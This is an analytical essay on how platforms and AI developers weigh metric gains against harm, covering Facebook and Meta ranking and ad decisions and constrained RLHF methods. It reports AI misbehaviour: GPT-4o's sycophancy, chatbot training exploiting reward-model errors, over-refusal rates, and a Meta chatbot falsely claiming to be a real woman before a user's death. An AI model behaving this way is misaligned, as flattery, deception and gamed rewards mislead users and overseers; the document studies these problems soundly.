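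Roose and colleagues give no effect sizes, so the harm Facebook accepted per session kept can't be calculated. The decision suggests that Facebook valued the extra reduction in objectionable posts less than the sessions it would have lost. Facebook may still have given that reduction some weight, because it might have accepted a smaller loss of sessions from a version between the two. The second version also changed both the number of posts demoted and the strength of the demotion, so it may have been better designed as well as weaker.

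Joe Osborne, a Facebook spokesman, replied that the company never changed the news feed solely because of the effect on time spent, and that the people who had talked to the newspaper had no authority to make decisions. His first claim is compatible with the internal summary, which gives the fall in sessions as the reason for trying another version but not as the only consideration in the final approval.

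A company's willingness to give up metric gains to reduce harm can also change with circumstances. Days after the US presidential election in November 2020, Facebook employees showed chief executive Mark Zuckerberg that false claims about the vote were going viral. He agreed to give more weight to an internal score for the quality of news publishers, although the effect of this change on time spent was unclear. Some employees wanted to keep the change, but Guy Rosen, the executive in charge of cleaning up the platform, said Facebook had always meant it to be temporary.

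### A limit on lost engagement

Facebook's main engagement metric was "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. Hagey and Horwitz report in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* that a like was worth one point, a reaction emoji five and a significant comment 30. Internal researchers found that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts. One part of the ranking formula, "downstream MSI", promoted posts that people further along a chain of reshares were likely to comment on or share. Early tests showed that reducing its role for civic and health posts slowed the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in the spring of 2020.

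Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, proposed extending the change to other topics. In an April 2020 memo about her meeting with Zuckerberg, she wrote that he was open to testing the idea, but "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact."

The company's replies did not directly answer the memo's point about a tradeoff. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, said any algorithm risks promoting content that is harmful to some users, and that the company had a team to reduce such problems as efficiently as possible. Andy Stone, a spokesman, said a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions.

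In August 2021 Facebook announced that it was expanding tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts. Backstrom said that the downsides of relying on engagement for sensitive topics outweighed the benefits. Facebook seems to have weighed harm from political and health posts more heavily than harm from other posts.

Stepanov's memo describes a guardrail metric, meaning a quantity that a change must not worsen by more than a set margin. This one protected engagement, though guardrails can also protect users. The margin doesn't set how much engagement can be lost for each percent of misinformation removed. Suppose it is a 0.1% loss of MSI. A change that lowers MSI by 0.05% and removes 1% of misinformation would pass, while one that lowers MSI by 0.2% and removes 30% would fail, although the second loses far less engagement for each percent of misinformation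 removed. A team could also launch ten small changes that each lower MSI by 0.05%, for a total loss well above the margin.

An undated internal note, *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, describes a test that could have measured how much harm came with each unit of metric gain. Facebook staff planned to compare three ways of slowing harmful reshares, including removing downstream MSI for all posts. The test would run for a month in most of the countries that Facebook considered most at risk, excluding the United States. Three test groups would together contain 3% of users, and a control group would contain another 1%. Staff would measure inflammatory content, misinformation, MSI and sessions in these groups. The note gives no results. It describes the three measures as tools for crises, and a comment below it mentions that Facebook had already demoted posts with long reshare chains in Sri Lanka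 and Ethiopia.

Facebook also weakened proposals for reasons other than engagement. *Facebook Executives Shut Down Efforts to Make the Site Less Divisive* (Horwitz and Seetharaman, 2020) describes a plan called "Sparing Sharing", which would have reduced the spread of posts that the most active accounts favoured. Someone who interacted with 1,500 posts had more influence on Facebook's algorithms than someone who interacted with 15, and the most active accounts were far more partisan than average. According to people briefed on the decision, Zuckerberg told the team to go ahead but to cut the weighting by 80%.

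Policy chief Joel Kaplan said he was concerned about the effect on publishers with enthusiastic followings, though this looks like another choice of a weaker setting to protect engagement. According to Roose and colleagues, policy executives also vetoed a plan to notify people who had interacted with false news, because they feared the notifications would go disproportionately to people who shared stories from right-wing sites. Rosen disputed this and said the tool had been less effective than hoped. Decisions like these don't show how much engagement Facebook would have given up to reduce harm.

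### Safety features that users must switch on

School districts in several US states are suing Meta and other social media companies over harm to students. Their brief, *Plaintiffs' Corrected Omnibus Opposition to Defendants' Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025), quotes internal documents about an early 2020 test that hid like counts on Instagram. The plaintiffs say that people in the test compared their likes with others' less often, and the effect was statistically significant for teenagers and for older users. Ad revenue fell by 1% and time spent by 0.29%. The plaintiffs claim that Meta shelved the feature because of these losses, then released it in 2021 as an optional setting, which 0.72% of users chose.

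If the plaintiffs are right, Meta was unwilling to give up 1% of ad revenue for the improvement. The quoted documents show that the improvement was statistically significant but not how large it was, so they can't be used to calculate the revenue lost per unit of harm avoided. They also suggest that Zuckerberg had doubts besides revenue. He saw "something nice" about not counting likes but was "unconvinced" that hiding them for everyone would be positive.

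An optional feature can have the same ratio of benefit to cost as a default setting and do far less good. Suppose that hiding likes helps every user equally and costs Meta the same revenue for each. If only 0.72% of users hide likes, the benefit and the cost are both 0.72% of what they would be if everyone did, so the ratio stays the same.

The plaintiffs make a similar claim about Take a Break, a reminder to stop after 20 minutes on the app. They say that Meta expected more than 99% of teenagers not to use it if they had to switch it on themselves, and that the adoption rate was 0.45%. According to the plaintiffs' brief, the team could not even test the reminder as a default for new teenage users, because managers regarded such a feature as a "one-way door" that would look bad to remove later.

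A company can launch an ordinary change on weak evidence and reverse it if the results disappoint. If it can't reverse a safety feature, it has reason to demand better evidence first. But that is a reason to test the feature on a small group, since otherwise the company won't find out what it would lose by making the feature the default.

Instagram head Adam Mosseri, questioned about the low use of Take a Break at an August 2026 trial in a separate case brought by four states, said that Meta launches many safety features and tries to improve them over time (Fortune, 2026). The reminder has been on by default for teenagers since Meta introduced teen accounts in 2024. Meta's *Beyond the Headlines* (2026) adds that in 2021 the company announced private accounts by default for new US users under 16, and that teen accounts limit who can contact teenagers and what they see.

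Meta has therefore accepted a default that, according to the plaintiffs, it once refused to test. But 29 states had sued it in 2023, so its decision in 2024 doesn't show what it would have given up without that pressure. In the *Social Media MDL Public Nuisance Order*, a federal judge refused to dismiss one school district's claims before trial, but did not decide whether they are true.

### How much revenue to lose over scam ads

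The most detailed figures are about advertising. They come from internal Meta documents that Reuters reported on in a 2025 series, which appears in the Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*. In late 2024 Meta projected that ads for scams and banned goods would bring in about 10% of that year's revenue, or $16 billion. In a February 2025 document, the team that vets suspicious advertisers was told not to take action that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of total revenue in the first half of the year, which Reuters put at about $135 million. The manager in charge wrote, "We have specific revenue guardrails." The limit included revenue from honest ads that the team blocked by mistake.

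Stone, the Meta spokesman, said the 0.15% came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit. He called the 10% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate ads. He said the true figure was lower but declined to give it. He also said user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58% in 18 months.

According to another document, ads with clear signs of fraud brought in about $7 billion a year, or $3.5 billion in six months. The $135 million limit is about 4% of the six-month figure. Meta could have blocked more than 4% of these ads within the limit, because it sells ad space by auction and can sell a blocked ad's space to another bidder. It also planned to cut the share of revenue from scams and banned goods from 10.1% in 2024 to 7.3% by the end of 2025. That cut is about nineteen times the limit, so the two figures are consistent only if Meta expected to replace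 most of the lost revenue, or if the limit was as flexible as Stone says.

Meta's rule for banning advertisers also implies a price. It banned them only if its systems were at least 95% certain that they were committing fraud. Let p be the probability of fraud, B the benefit of banning a fraudster and C the cost of banning an honest advertiser. A ban is worthwhile if

p × B > (1 − p) × C

A threshold of 95% makes sense if one wrongful ban is as bad as leaving 19 fraudsters in place. Meta charged likely fraudsters below the threshold higher prices for their ads, so the benefit of banning a fraudster is only the extra benefit over a surcharge. According to Stone, tests of the surcharge showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower ad revenue.

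The documents sometimes describe a direct choice between stronger and weaker enforcement. In May 2025, Meta staff found 800 Chinese ad accounts that had generated $28 million in rule-breaking ads in a month. Most of the spending came from accounts with special protection through Meta's partner agencies. When someone asked whether Meta would punish the agencies, a colleague said no because "the revenue impact is too high". The team instead proposed closing accounts responsible for $2.8 million. Meta told Reuters that these numbers were not final and that it had removed many dozens of accounts.

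Meta also estimated that verifying every advertiser's identity would cost about $2 billion plus up to 4.8% of revenue, or up to $7.9 billion a year based on its 2024 revenue of $164.5 billion. In countries that required verification, Meta's tests found that scam ads fell by as much as 29%. If worldwide verification had the same effect on the 15 billion high-risk scam ads that Meta estimated it showed each day, it would prevent about 4.4 billion a day, at a first-year cost of roughly $6 per thousand ads prevented.

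Meta decided against it, which suggests that preventing a thousand scam ads was worth less than $6 to the company, if its managers trusted these figures. The estimate is rough because it combines the highest cost with the largest effect. The cost per ad would be higher if the effect were smaller, or lower if Meta lost less revenue. Stone said that verification was "not a silver bullet" and worked best alongside other, higher-impact tools, and that 70% of Meta's revenue now came from advertisers it considered verified.

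Results from one country can be a poor guide to what a worldwide change would cost. When Taiwan required verification, Meta's system showed the blocked ads more often to users elsewhere. Meta recovered much of the revenue this way, and staff noted that the harm also shifted to those users. Figures for Taiwan alone would therefore overstate the harm prevented, and Meta's total revenue would understate the cost of requiring verification everywhere.

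A government can also change the calculation with fines, as Taiwan did. Meta staff wrote that the company would be fined $180,000 for every unverified scam ad. Ads that broke Meta's own rules brought in about $342 million a year in Taiwan, so 1,900 fines would cancel out that revenue. Staff calculated that the fines for ignoring the law would exceed Meta's total profits in Taiwan, and Meta complied.

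### A launch with no measure of the harm

OpenAI had no figure for sycophancy to weigh against the gains when it released its GPT-4o update in April 2025, so the release doesn't show how much sycophancy the company was willing to accept for those gains. A launch review based only on metrics will give the same result as if any unmeasured harm were zero.

The withdrawal is more informative, because OpenAI gave up the measured gains to remove the sycophancy. A company can sometimes turn a vague warning, such as the expert testers' remark that the model felt off, into a number before launch. For example, it could count how often the old and new models endorse a user's false claim or bad plan.

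### Fifteen versions of a social chatbot

Meta has published unusually detailed results for the model behind the AI characters that people can create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Nie and colleagues describe 15 versions, seven from before the public launch in July 2024 and eight from after. They compared each post-launch version with the existing model in a seven-day test, usually with 10% of traffic in each group. "Breadth" is how regularly people used the chatbot during the week, and "depth" is how much they used it, counting only people who used it at all.

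Before each test, a reward model compared the new version's replies with the old version's. The table shows how often it preferred the new version, on prompts from users and from internal testers, and the percentage change in engagement.

| Version | Win rate, user prompts | Win rate, internal prompts | Breadth | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 52.2 | 49.7 | −0.4 | +3.5 |
| 9 | 53.6 | 59.4 | +1.7 | +1.4 |
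| 10 | 63.7 | 65.8 | +2.1 | +3.8 |
| 11 | 66.5 | 63.7 | +4.5 | +18.2 |
| 12 | 70.7 | 43.7 | +0.1 | −2.9 |
| 13 | 58.8 | 57.3 | +2.1 | +19.4 |
| 14 | 68.1 | 57.3 | +8.8 | +11.2 |
| 15 | 55.7 | 50.3 | +0.4 | +5.0 |

Version 12 had the highest win rate on user prompts and the lowest on internal ones. Depth fell by 2.9% (Fieller interval −5.6 to −0.2), and breadth barely changed. Nie and colleagues conclude that training had exploited the reward model's errors on user prompts, which resembled that model's training data. They now aim for a win rate of about 60%, set 65% as an upper limit, and treat a large gap between the two kinds of prompts as a warning.

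The evidence for a limit of exactly 65% is weak. Versions 11 and 14 exceeded it on user prompts and were among the most successful. According to the report, versions 13 to 15 kept to the limit, but version 14 did so only when scored by a second reward model (64.0%), which compares two replies side by side. Elsewhere the report mentions keeping win rates below 70%, which would have excluded only version 12. Version 12 stands out more clearly in the gap between user and internal prompts, which was 27 points for that version and no more than 11 for any other. But one failure is too little evidence to choose between these rules.

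The cap was a response to lost engagement, and these results don't show that it also limits harm. To limit harm, Meta deploys a new model only if it passes automated safety evaluations and red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke unsafe behaviour. Automatic filters also reject unsafe prompts and replies during conversations.

Under such a gate, harm doesn't count against a model that passes, and no gain in engagement can make up for failing. If two models pass, the company can launch the more engaging one even if it gives several times as many unsafe replies as the other. Nie and colleagues publish neither the thresholds nor the rate of unsafe replies for each version, so readers can't tell whether harm rose with engagement, or by how much per unit of engagement gained.

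The reported rate of "instruction violations" fell from 26.6% in version 2 to 5.8% in version 8, and from about 27% to 16% over the whole project on a broader set of prompts. These are failures to follow a character's instructions, such as using the wrong tone or refusing to discuss an appropriate topic. A model that faithfully played a manipulative character would do well on this measure. The share of harmless requests that the model wrongly refused also fell, from 19.6% to 14.6% on internal prompts. That is an improvement, but a model that refuses less often may also comply with more harmful requests, so this figure should be reported with a matching rate of unsafe replies.

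According to the report, users often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when flattery is common, so a model trained to predict thumbs-ups learned to favour flattery. This was one of several reasons Nie and colleagues decided not to use its predictions directly as a reward in reinforcement learning. They used the predictions only to help choose training examples, and they do not report how sycophantic any version was.

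They also did not measure how the chatbot affected people's lives. Some users may have become less lonely, while others may have grown dependent on a character, lost sleep or believed it was a real person. These effects are worth measuring because romantic role-play was common enough to have its own category in Meta's data.

A gate also depends on the rules it enforces. Reuters reported in August 2025 that Meta's internal standards for chatbots had allowed "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta's legal, policy and engineering staff had approved the standards. After Reuters asked about these passages, Meta removed them and called them erroneous. Reuters also reported, citing two people familiar with the meetings, that Zuckerberg had complained in meetings in 2024 that safety restrictions made the chatbots boring. Meta did not comment on his reported complaint.

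Reuters also described the death in March 2025 of a 76-year-old man with cognitive impairment. A Meta chatbot called "Big sis Billie" had repeatedly told him that it was a real woman and invited him to an apartment in New York. He fell while hurrying to catch a train there and died three days later. Whichever model the chatbot used, a test that measured only engagement would have counted his conversations as a gain.

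## Pricing or capping harm during training

Companies that choose among finished versions leave outsiders to infer how much gain they would give up to reduce harm. A developer can instead decide this before training. One way is to train the system to maximize

G − λH

where G is the metric gain, H is the harm and λ is a fixed price per unit of harm. The other way is to set a cap, an absolute limit that applies during training, and maximize G while keeping H at or below it.

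### How a cap implies a price

Suppose the most gain a system can achieve with harm H is G = 6√H. Each further unit of harm then allows less extra gain than the one before. If training subtracts 2 from the gain for each unit of harm, more harm improves the net score until the slope, 3/√H, falls to 2. Training then ends at H = 2.25 and G = 9.

For a cap c, the standard method combines the goal and the cap in one expression, the Lagrangian:

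L = G − λ(H − c)

Here the developer chooses c, and λ, now called the Lagrange multiplier, follows from it. Setting the derivative with respect to H to zero gives

dG/dH = λ

With a cap of 1, the best point is at the cap, where the slope is 3, so λ = 3. A developer who set a fixed penalty of 3 per unit of harm would therefore end at the same point as one who set a cap of 1. With a cap of 4, λ = 1.5.

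The multiplier is the shadow price of the cap, meaning the extra gain per unit of harm added to the cap. Here it is 3, so raising the cap from 1 to 1.1 raises the gain by about 0.3, from 6 to 6.29. Its inverse is the marginal exchange rate, here a third of a unit of harm per unit of gain. If the system would stay under the cap anyway, raising the cap adds no gain and the multiplier is zero.

Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, use this relationship to choose among a language model's answers without retraining it. They score each answer by its reward minus λ times its harm. They prove that, for the best policy under a KL penalty, average harm never rises as λ rises, so they can find the λ for a given cap by trying a value on a small set of prompts, then raising it if harm is too high or lowering it if harm is too low.

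### When the frontier bends the other way

A price and a cap give the same result in this example because the frontier is smooth and concave, meaning that it flattens as harm rises. Suppose instead that G = 0.75H² for harm between 0 and 4, which might happen if mild exaggeration barely raised sales but outright lies raised them a lot. With a cap of 2, the best gain is 3, and the slope there is also 3. But at a price of 3, that point is worth 3 − 3 × 2 = −3, while zero harm and the maximum of 4 are both worth 0. Any lower price leads to H = 4 and any higher price leads to H = 0, so no price leads to H = 2.

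A system that switched at random between the two extremes would average H = 2 and G = 6, twice the gain of the point at the cap, so mixing fills in the dip in the frontier. Chittepu and colleagues prove that a price and a cap agree by optimizing over all probability distributions over answers, which include such mixtures. They also assume that some policy keeps harm strictly below the cap. The proof does not carry over to training a neural network, which adjusts the network's parameters instead. A mixture may also satisfy a cap on average harm with half of its outputs at the worst level.

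### When the frontier moves

A developer rarely knows the frontier before training, and a better model or new data can shift it. The table compares a fixed price of 2 with a cap of 2.25, which give the same result on the original frontier.

| Frontier | Harm at price 2 | Gain at price 2 | Gain at cap 2.25 | Shadow price of cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4√H | 1.00 | 4.0 | 6.0 | 1.33 |
| 6√H | 2.25 | 9.0 | 9.0 | 2.00 |
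| 9√H | 5.06 | 20.3 | 13.5 | 3.00 |

When the system gets better at turning harm into gain, harm more than doubles under a fixed price, whereas under a cap harm stays the same and the shadow price changes. If 2 is the developer's true price for a unit of harm, the cap gives up worthwhile gains on the steepest frontier and allows harm that isn't worth the gain on the flattest. Which mistake is worse depends on how fast the damage grows as harm rises, both in training and at release.

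### Finding the multiplier during training

A developer who sets a cap doesn't need to know the frontier, because the training program can search for the multiplier. Each step works as follows:

1. The model answers a batch of prompts, and a scorer estimates the average harm of the answers.
2. If the estimate is above the cap, the program raises λ. If it is below the cap, the program lowers λ, though never below zero.
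3. The program subtracts λ times each answer's harm from its reward and updates the model to make the answers with the best results more likely.

Han (2026), in *Safety as a Budget*, changes the multiplier λ by half the difference between measured harm and the cap. With a cap of 10%, for example, measured harm of 20% raises λ by 0.05. *IR³* (2026) uses the same kind of rule to keep a measure of reward hacking under a ceiling, and compares the multiplier to a thermostat.

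Suppose a developer applies Han's rule to the frontier G = 6√H with a cap of 1, starting from a multiplier of λ = 2, and the model adjusts fully to each new λ. Harm starts at 2.25. The rule raises λ to 2.63, 2.78 and then 2.86, which lowers harm to 1.31, 1.17 and 1.10, respectively. The multiplier gradually approaches 3.

Real models adjust more slowly. The multiplier keeps rising while harm is above the cap, so it can overshoot and make harm swing around the cap. On the frontier that bends the other way, harm would keep jumping between 0 and 4 as λ crossed 3. Standard guarantees for this method cover only the average of the models produced during training, but a developer releases one of them. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) proposes a modified update intended to make the final model converge.

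### The first experiments with language models

In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) asked crowdworkers to rank answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness and to label each answer safe or unsafe. They used the helpfulness rankings to train a reward model and the harmlessness data to train a cost model, which should give harmful answers positive scores and safe ones negative scores. Ideally no answer would score above zero, but that is hard to guarantee, so they capped the average cost instead, at −3 in the later rounds of training. Capping the average does not limit the share of harmful answers. If nine answers scored −5 and a tenth scored +10, the average would be −3.5, which is within the cap.

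Over three rounds of training, Alpaca-7B's share of harmful answers fell from 53.08% to 2.45% on test prompts, many of them designed to provoke harm. Its helpfulness rating from human evaluators rose by 364 Elo points, equivalent to winning about 89% of comparisons with the original model. Harm can fall while the metric rises when a system starts far from its frontier. These improvements can't all be attributed to the multiplier, because each round also used new training data.

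Dai and colleagues also tried seven fixed weights on the harm penalty, between 0.01 and 100. Weights of 0.5 or less and 5 or more improved one goal at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 were more balanced, but GPT-4 still judged the results worse than those of the adaptive multiplier. In theory, some fixed weight should match the multiplier on a smooth, concave frontier, so either the right weight was not among the seven or the changes in λ during training mattered.

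Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, used multipliers to limit the proxy metric instead of a harm. They trained GPT-2 to continue everyday conversations, using one reward for similarity to a reference reply and another for matching its intent. They estimated quality with an average of other automatic measures, which rose and then fell as each reward increased. They called the turning points proxy points, and trained models to reach them while staying as close as possible to the original model. If a reward went past its proxy point, its multiplier could turn negative and push the reward back down.

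This method achieved higher quality than training with fixed weights when Moskovitz and colleagues allowed each method ten preliminary runs for tuning. It also held up better when training lasted three times as long. Targets 10% above or below the proxy points gave worse results. Finding the proxy points requires some access to the gold measure. The experiment used only automatic measures, so it doesn't show that people would have preferred the results.

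### How much usefulness survives a cap

Han trained Qwen3-VL-2B, a model with 2 billion parameters, to decline harmful requests that combine text and images. In the table, harm is the share of about 1,000 adversarial prompts that got a harmful answer, according to a judge model. The judge helped select the training prompts but never supplied the reward. Refusals are the share of 100 harmless queries that Qwen3-VL-2B declined.

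| Training | Final λ | Harm (%) | Refusals (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0 | 12.2 | 4 |
| Cap of 20% | 0 | 12.0 | 2 |
| Cap of 10% | 1.42 | 7.6 | 3 |
| Cap of 5% | 3.78 | 6.5 | 3 |
| Fixed price of 1.42 | 1.42 | 12.0 | 4 |
| Fixed price of 2 | 2 | 8.1 | 5 |

In this experiment, tighter caps reduced harm without increasing refusals, and accuracy on a general test of image understanding was at least as high as before training. The model had not yet met the 5% cap when the run ended after 80 steps. Estimated harm on the training prompts was still 9%, and λ was still rising. In three runs with different random seeds, the 10% cap lowered harm by 4.6, 5.7 and 0.2 points.

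A fixed penalty weight of 2, close to the multiplier's peak under the 10% cap, did about as well as the cap. A weight of 1.42, the multiplier's final value, did no better than no penalty. If training had fully converged, the final value should have been the right fixed weight, but in such a short run the multiplier's earlier, higher values affected the result. The weight of 2 worked less well with another harm scorer, leaving harm at 9.7%.

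A multiplier can rise without affecting the model. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common training method, compares several answers to the same prompt and divides the differences in reward by their standard deviation. In Han's setup, the reward for an answer to a harmful request is 1 − (1 + λ) × harm, where λ is the multiplier. A higher λ increases the differences and the standard deviation in the same proportion, so λ cancels out. With standard GRPO, λ rose above 3, but harm averaged 10.2%, compared with 8.9% without a cap.

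After Han fixed this problem and corrected errors in the harm scores, training with the 10% cap reduced the harm rate to 4.8%, and the model refused 4% of the harmless queries. Instructing the original model to decline harmful requests gave a similar harm rate, 5.0%, but the model then refused 25% of the harmless queries.

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, use a fixed penalty that applies only above the cap:

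G − λ × max(0, H − c)

On the frontier G = 6√H with a cap of 1, any λ of 3 or more gives exactly H = 1, because harm below the cap isn't penalized and the penalty on harm above it exceeds the added gain. So λ only has to be large enough. If rewards lie between 0 and R, a λ of R/ε guarantees that the best policy exceeds the cap by at most ε. For rewards of up to 10 and a tolerance of 0.1, this λ is 100. In practice, Pandit and colleagues chose a moderate value by trial.

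On 1,172 prompts, human evaluators preferred the model trained with the new penalty to a Safe RLHF model about 54% of the time for helpfulness and 59% for harmlessness, counting ties as half. The two models also used different harm scores, so the comparison doesn't show how much the penalty contributed.

Adaptive multipliers do not always beat fixed ones. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares the two on simulated control tasks, using the same trained network. On the CarGoal task, the adaptive multiplier reduced violations of the cost limit by 2.3 percentage points but also reduced the reward. On the Ant task, it increased both reward and cost.

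### The harm score as a second proxy

All of these methods control a harm score, which is itself a proxy. Han shows that if the multiplier settles, then

true harm = cap − bias

where the bias is how much the scorer overstates average harm. With a cap of 10%, a scorer that overstates harm by 4 points leads to true harm of 6%, and one that understates it by 4 points leads to 14%. Larger errors can push λ to its maximum or switch the cap off. When Han altered the scores to understate harm without changing how they ranked the answers, λ fell to zero and harm stayed at 12.2%. A scorer that ranks answers well can therefore still make a cap useless.

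Han corrected the scores using a few hundred labelled answers, collected at different stages of training because the bias changed as the model changed. But the labels depend on which judge supplies them. For the model trained with a 10% cap, the estimated harm was 15.0% with a second judge that could see the images, instead of 7.6%.

A harm score can also respond to the wrong features. Pandit and colleagues found that the cost model from Safe RLHF reacted to alarming words. For example, it labeled an answer unsafe for telling a novelist to call a locksmith. On XSTest, a benchmark that mixes harmful requests with harmless ones that look dangerous, it scored 0.07, compared with 0.91 for their own cost model and 0.89 for human reviewers. They blame the use of rankings, which force the cost model to rate one of two safe answers as more harmful. They train their own model only on safe and unsafe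 labels. However, Dai and colleagues had found that using a safety classifier's scores alone did much less to reduce harm, so labels without rankings are not always better.

Optimization can make unsafe answers common even when a safety filter's average error is tiny. In *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026) consider a system that discards answers with poor safety scores and returns the remaining answer with the highest reward. Suppose 1% of samples are unsafe answers that pass the filter and have higher rewards than any safe answer. The system returns one of them 63% of the time with 100 samples and 99% with 500.

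Wachi and colleagues prove that keeping the distribution of final answers close to the distribution of answers that pass the filter limits this effect. If 1% of the answers that pass are unsafe and the chi-squared divergence between the two distributions, another measure of distance, is at most 1, the system returns an unsafe answer at most about 11% of the time, however many samples it draws. But the limit does not remove the unsafe answers that the filter let through.

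Methods developed for reward models may also help with harm scores. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), retraining a reward model on fresh human feedback slows overoptimization, though each round helps less than the last. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste (2024) found that optimizing conservatively against several reward models, with a small KL penalty, prevented overoptimization without reducing performance.

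Other researchers have made the cap stricter. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) tests a trained model on separate data and returns it only if an upper confidence bound on its harm is within the cap. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) constrains the whole distribution of harm scores relative to the original model's, so that many very safe answers cannot make up for a few very harmful ones. Both methods still rely on a learned harm score, so the developer also needs a measure of harm that training never uses.

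### Limiting change instead of harm

A KL penalty discourages any change in a model's answers, including changes that make it safer. If Dai and colleagues had kept Alpaca-7B very close to its starting point, about half of its answers to their test prompts would have remained harmful. Han's results include two versions trained with corrected scores and the same 10% cap. The one that changed more, with about twice the KL divergence, gave fewer harmful answers (4.8% compared with 6.1%).

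In Gao's experiments, early stopping had the same effect on gold reward as a KL penalty. It doesn't limit harm either, unless the developer measures harm and uses the measurement to decide when to stop. Even then, the developer can choose only among the models that one run passes through, while a multiplier can steer training towards other models that achieve more gain with the same harm. Moskovitz and colleagues point out that early stopping is especially awkward with several rewards, because each stops being a good proxy at a different point.

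Early stopping has an advantage when the harm score is unreliable. The model never trains against that score, so it is less likely to learn harmful answers that the score misses.

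## Ratios or absolute limits as the rule for deployment

After training, a company must decide whether to release the result, and its decision can depend on which rule it uses. Suppose it can launch one of three new versions of a product or keep the current one. In the table, gain is the rise in the proxy metric and harm is the rise in side-effect harm, both compared with the current version.

| Version | Gain | Harm | Harm per unit of gain | Gain − 3 × harm |
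|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.2 | 0.10 | 1.40 |
| B | 10 | 2 | 0.20 | 4.00 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.44 |

A company that wants the least harm per unit of gain would launch C. If it thinks that avoiding a unit of harm is worth 3 units of gain, it would launch B. If it allows at most 1 unit of harm and takes the largest gain within that limit, it would launch A.

These results depend largely on the weight of 3 given to harm and the cap of 1. Moving from A to B adds 8 units of gain and 1.8 of harm, so B is the best choice if each unit of harm counts for less than 4.4 units of gain. A is best at weights between 4.4 and 8.3, and C between 8.3 and 25. Above 25, the company should launch nothing. The cap of 1 leads to the same choice here, A, as a weight between 4.4 and 8.3.

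Choosing the version with the lowest ratio of harm to gain ignores the size of the gain. A fourth version with a gain of 0.01 and harm of 0.0001 would beat the other three, although hardly anyone would notice the difference. The rule looks more objective because it doesn't require anyone to decide how much harm a unit of gain justifies or to set a cap on harm.

### Net benefit

The last column of the table is net benefit, G − λH, with the weight λ set at 3. Health economists use the same idea with money. If a health service will pay up to £25,000 for a year of healthy life, a treatment that costs £40,000 and adds two such years has a net benefit of £10,000.

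Stinnett and Mullahy proposed net benefit in *Net Health Benefits* (1998) because cost-effectiveness ratios are awkward to analyse statistically. Net benefit also avoids the misleading signs of ratios. Raising the metric by 2 while cutting harm by 1 gives a harm-to-metric ratio of −0.5, and so does lowering the metric by 2 while raising harm by 1. If one unit of harm is weighted as 3 units of the metric, the net benefits are 5 and −5.

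Net benefit also has a bounded confidence interval, even when the gain is close to zero. In the earlier example, a gain of 2.0 with a standard error of 1.1 and harm of 1.0 with a standard error of 0.3 gave an unbounded interval for the exchange rate. If a unit of harm counts as much as a unit of gain, the net benefit is 1.0, with an interval from −1.2 to 3.2. The interval includes zero, so we still can't tell whether the change is worthwhile, but we have a range for how good or bad it is likely to be.

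People who disagree about how much gain should offset a unit of harm can calculate net benefit at several exchange rates. If the standard error of the gain is 0.8 and there is no other evidence, the probability that the change is worthwhile is 88% at a rate of 1 unit of gain per unit of harm, 50% at a rate of 2 and 20% at a rate of 3. Health economists plot such probabilities as a curve. They still publish ratios as well, because a reader can compare a ratio with any exchange rate, whereas a single net benefit figure assumes one rate.

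### Spending a limited tolerance for harm

Ratios are more useful when a company can launch several changes at once. Suppose A, B and C are separate changes whose effects add up, and the company will accept 1 unit of harm in total. If it starts with the lowest ratio, it launches C and A, for a gain of 2.5 and harm of 0.22. It can then launch B for 39% of users, which uses the remaining 0.78 units of harm and brings the total gain to 6.4. If it instead starts with B because B has the largest gain, it can launch B for only half of its users, for a total gain of 5.

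Ranking changes by harm per unit of gain gets the most gain from a fixed allowance of harm when the changes are independent and the company can deploy them in part. It fails when the company must choose one of several alternatives, because choosing one means giving up the others.

Companies can also use ratios to compare very different changes, such as a new notification schedule and a new ranking formula, if both teams measure the same gain and the same harm, but this condition is hard to meet. One can't directly compare the minutes that Facebook lost per point of toxicity with degrees of warmth per like on X. A company that tracks several harms would first have to agree on how to weight them by severity.

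A third use is to identify versions that a cap would allow even though they add too much harm for their gain. Suppose the company develops a version D with a gain of 2.1 and harm of 0.95. D is within the cap of 1 and has a slightly larger gain than A, so a company that takes the largest gain under the cap would launch D. Compared with A, D adds 0.75 units of harm for 0.1 units of gain, or 7.5 units of harm per unit of gain. If each unit of harm offsets 3 units of gain, D is worse than launching nothing.

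D's average ratio is only 0.45, so the company would notice this only by calculating the marginal rate between A and D.

### Scale, severity and who gets hurt

A ratio does not measure scale. If B reached a hundred times as many people, it might bring 1,000 units of gain and 200 of harm, but the ratio would still be 0.2. A regulator who approved products by ratio alone would treat a small trial and a worldwide launch alike.

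Net benefit takes account of scale, but a large enough gain can outweigh any harm. If one unit of harm counts as much as 3 units of gain, a gain of 31 justifies 10 units of harm, even if each unit is a death. Giving harm more weight only raises the gain required. For people who think no amount of extra engagement could justify a death, the right rule is an absolute limit on harm.

This objection can't apply to every trade that involves severe harm. Vaccines occasionally cause serious injuries, and most people accept them because the same population gets a much larger benefit. Trades are harder to defend when the people harmed receive none of the gain and never agreed to the risk. For example, a false rumour can increase engagement on a platform while harming someone who doesn't use it.

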